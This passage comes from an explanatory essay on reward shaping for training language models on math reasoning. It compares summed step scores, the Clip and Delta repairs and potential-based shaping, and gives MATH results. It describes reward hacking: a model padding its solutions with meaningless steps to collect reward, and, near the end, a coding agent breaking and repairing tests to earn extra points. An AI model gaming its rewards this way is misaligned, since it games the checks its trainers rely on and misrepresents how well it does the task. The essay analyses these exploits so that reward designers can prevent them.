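The bicycle came back to places it had already been, but a text never returns to an earlier state, because each step makes it longer. It therefore has no loops whose rewards must sum to zero. We can write any reward for steps of text as a change in potential by letting the potential be the total reward so far. But the theorem requires the potential to be zero at the end of the text, and this potential equals all the reward the model has collected. The padded solution has the same problem as the exit that keeps its potential in the earlier example.

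### Two repairs

Gao and colleagues tried two ways to stop the padding. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from each step's score and replaces any positive result with 0. Good steps then get no reward and bad steps get a negative one, so the model can't gain by adding steps.

The second, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. But the second-to-last step gets its full score, and the last gets nothing because the check on the final answer already covers it. For the five good steps in the example, with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, the rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0. They add up to 0.98, the score of the first step. Because the sum telescopes, adding more steps would leave the total at 0.98.

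The table compares these repairs with true potential-based shaping for a solution of the five good steps, and for the same solution followed by 100 meaningless steps that score 0.13 each. It leaves out the reward for a correct answer. The Clip threshold of 0.9 and the score of 0.6 for the bare question are assumptions.

| Reward for steps | Five good steps | With 100 meaningless steps |
|---|---|---|
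| Sum of scores | 4.78 | 17.78 |
| Clip | 0 | −77.00 |
| Delta | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Potential-based | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The next table shows how many problems the model solved on MATH, a standard test of competition mathematics, when it always wrote the most likely next token and when it chose tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Training reward | Most likely tokens | Random choice |
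|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| With summed scores, after one pass through the data | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| With Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| With Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Summing the scores left the model much worse than before training, and it kept getting worse in later passes. The repairs removed the damage, but the model did little better with them than when it learned from correct answers alone. When the model wrote its most likely answer, the best repair gained less than one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

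The results for other models make a small benefit more believable. Gao and colleagues compared the combination of Clip and Delta with the plain reward for correct answers on six models of two sizes. The combination scored 0.4 to 1.8 points higher on all six when the models sampled tokens at random, and up to 0.9 points higher on five of the six when they always chose the most likely token.

They also examined two simpler remedies, dividing the scores by the number of steps and subtracting a fixed penalty for each step. Both could still reward padding. For example, a solution that repeated its final sentence enough times could score higher than the original.

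### Why Delta only resembles the potential-based form

Delta limits what the model can gain from padding, but it does not meet the conditions of the theorem. Potential-based shaping adds the new score minus the old one to the reward, so the total added depends only on the question, which the model can't change. Delta instead subtracts the new score from the old one, so the total depends on the score of the first step, which the model chooses.

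Suppose the model can begin in two ways. One first step scores 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 70% of the time. The other scores 0.5 and leads to a correct answer 75% of the time. If a correct answer earns 5 points, the first option earns 0.9 + 3.5 = 4.40 points on average and the second earns 0.5 + 3.75 = 4.25. The model therefore gets more reward by choosing the first option, even though it leads to a correct answer less often.

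The same bias affects later steps. When the model learns from a step, it uses the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, which Gao and colleagues prove equals the step's own score plus the reward for a correct answer. The same score is subtracted from the previous step's reward, which this sum leaves out. This is look-ahead advice with the negative of the score as the potential, but without the correction that Wiewiora and colleagues showed is needed when the agent chooses an action.

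A model trained with Delta alone therefore still has a small incentive to delay finishing, because another pointless step brings its own positive score while the final step brings none. Applying Clip first removes this incentive because it leaves no score above zero.

Clip alone can also change the best policy. With a threshold of 0.9, a correct solution with six steps scored 0 loses 5.4 points, which is more than the reward for a correct answer. The model would get more reward by giving a wrong answer in a few steps that look right. This matters most for unusual solutions, because the process reward model may give their correct steps low scores.

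To satisfy the theorem, a designer could use the process reward model's score as the potential. Each step would earn the new score minus the old one, starting from a score for the question alone, and the potential would drop to zero when the text ended or reached its maximum length. The old score can be subtracted from the new one without a discount factor because this training doesn't discount rewards. Gao and colleagues also penalize the model for drifting too far from its original behavior, but the theorem would still apply because the shaping would subtract the same amount from every policy for a given question.

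They did not test this version, and it might not help much because, as in the grid worlds, a critic that predicts returns accurately would cancel the effect of the potential. Delta, by contrast, favors high-scoring steps throughout training. This may be why it helps, but it also means that Delta can change what the model learns.

The length-based potential in *Length Value Model* would also have to drop to zero at the end of every text to meet the conditions.

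The same distinction applies to language models that work in several turns, for example by editing a program and running its tests. If such an agent earns 1 point each time a failing test passes, it can break the test and repair it for another point. If it instead earns the change in the number of passing tests, it loses a point when it breaks a test. At the end it keeps one point for each additional test that passes, so this reward is potential-based shaping only if the designer takes those points back. A designer who wants as many passing tests as possible should let the agent keep these points, because they are part of the task reward. If the tests are only a rough guide to whether the program works, the designer should take the points back and reward the agent using a better check.
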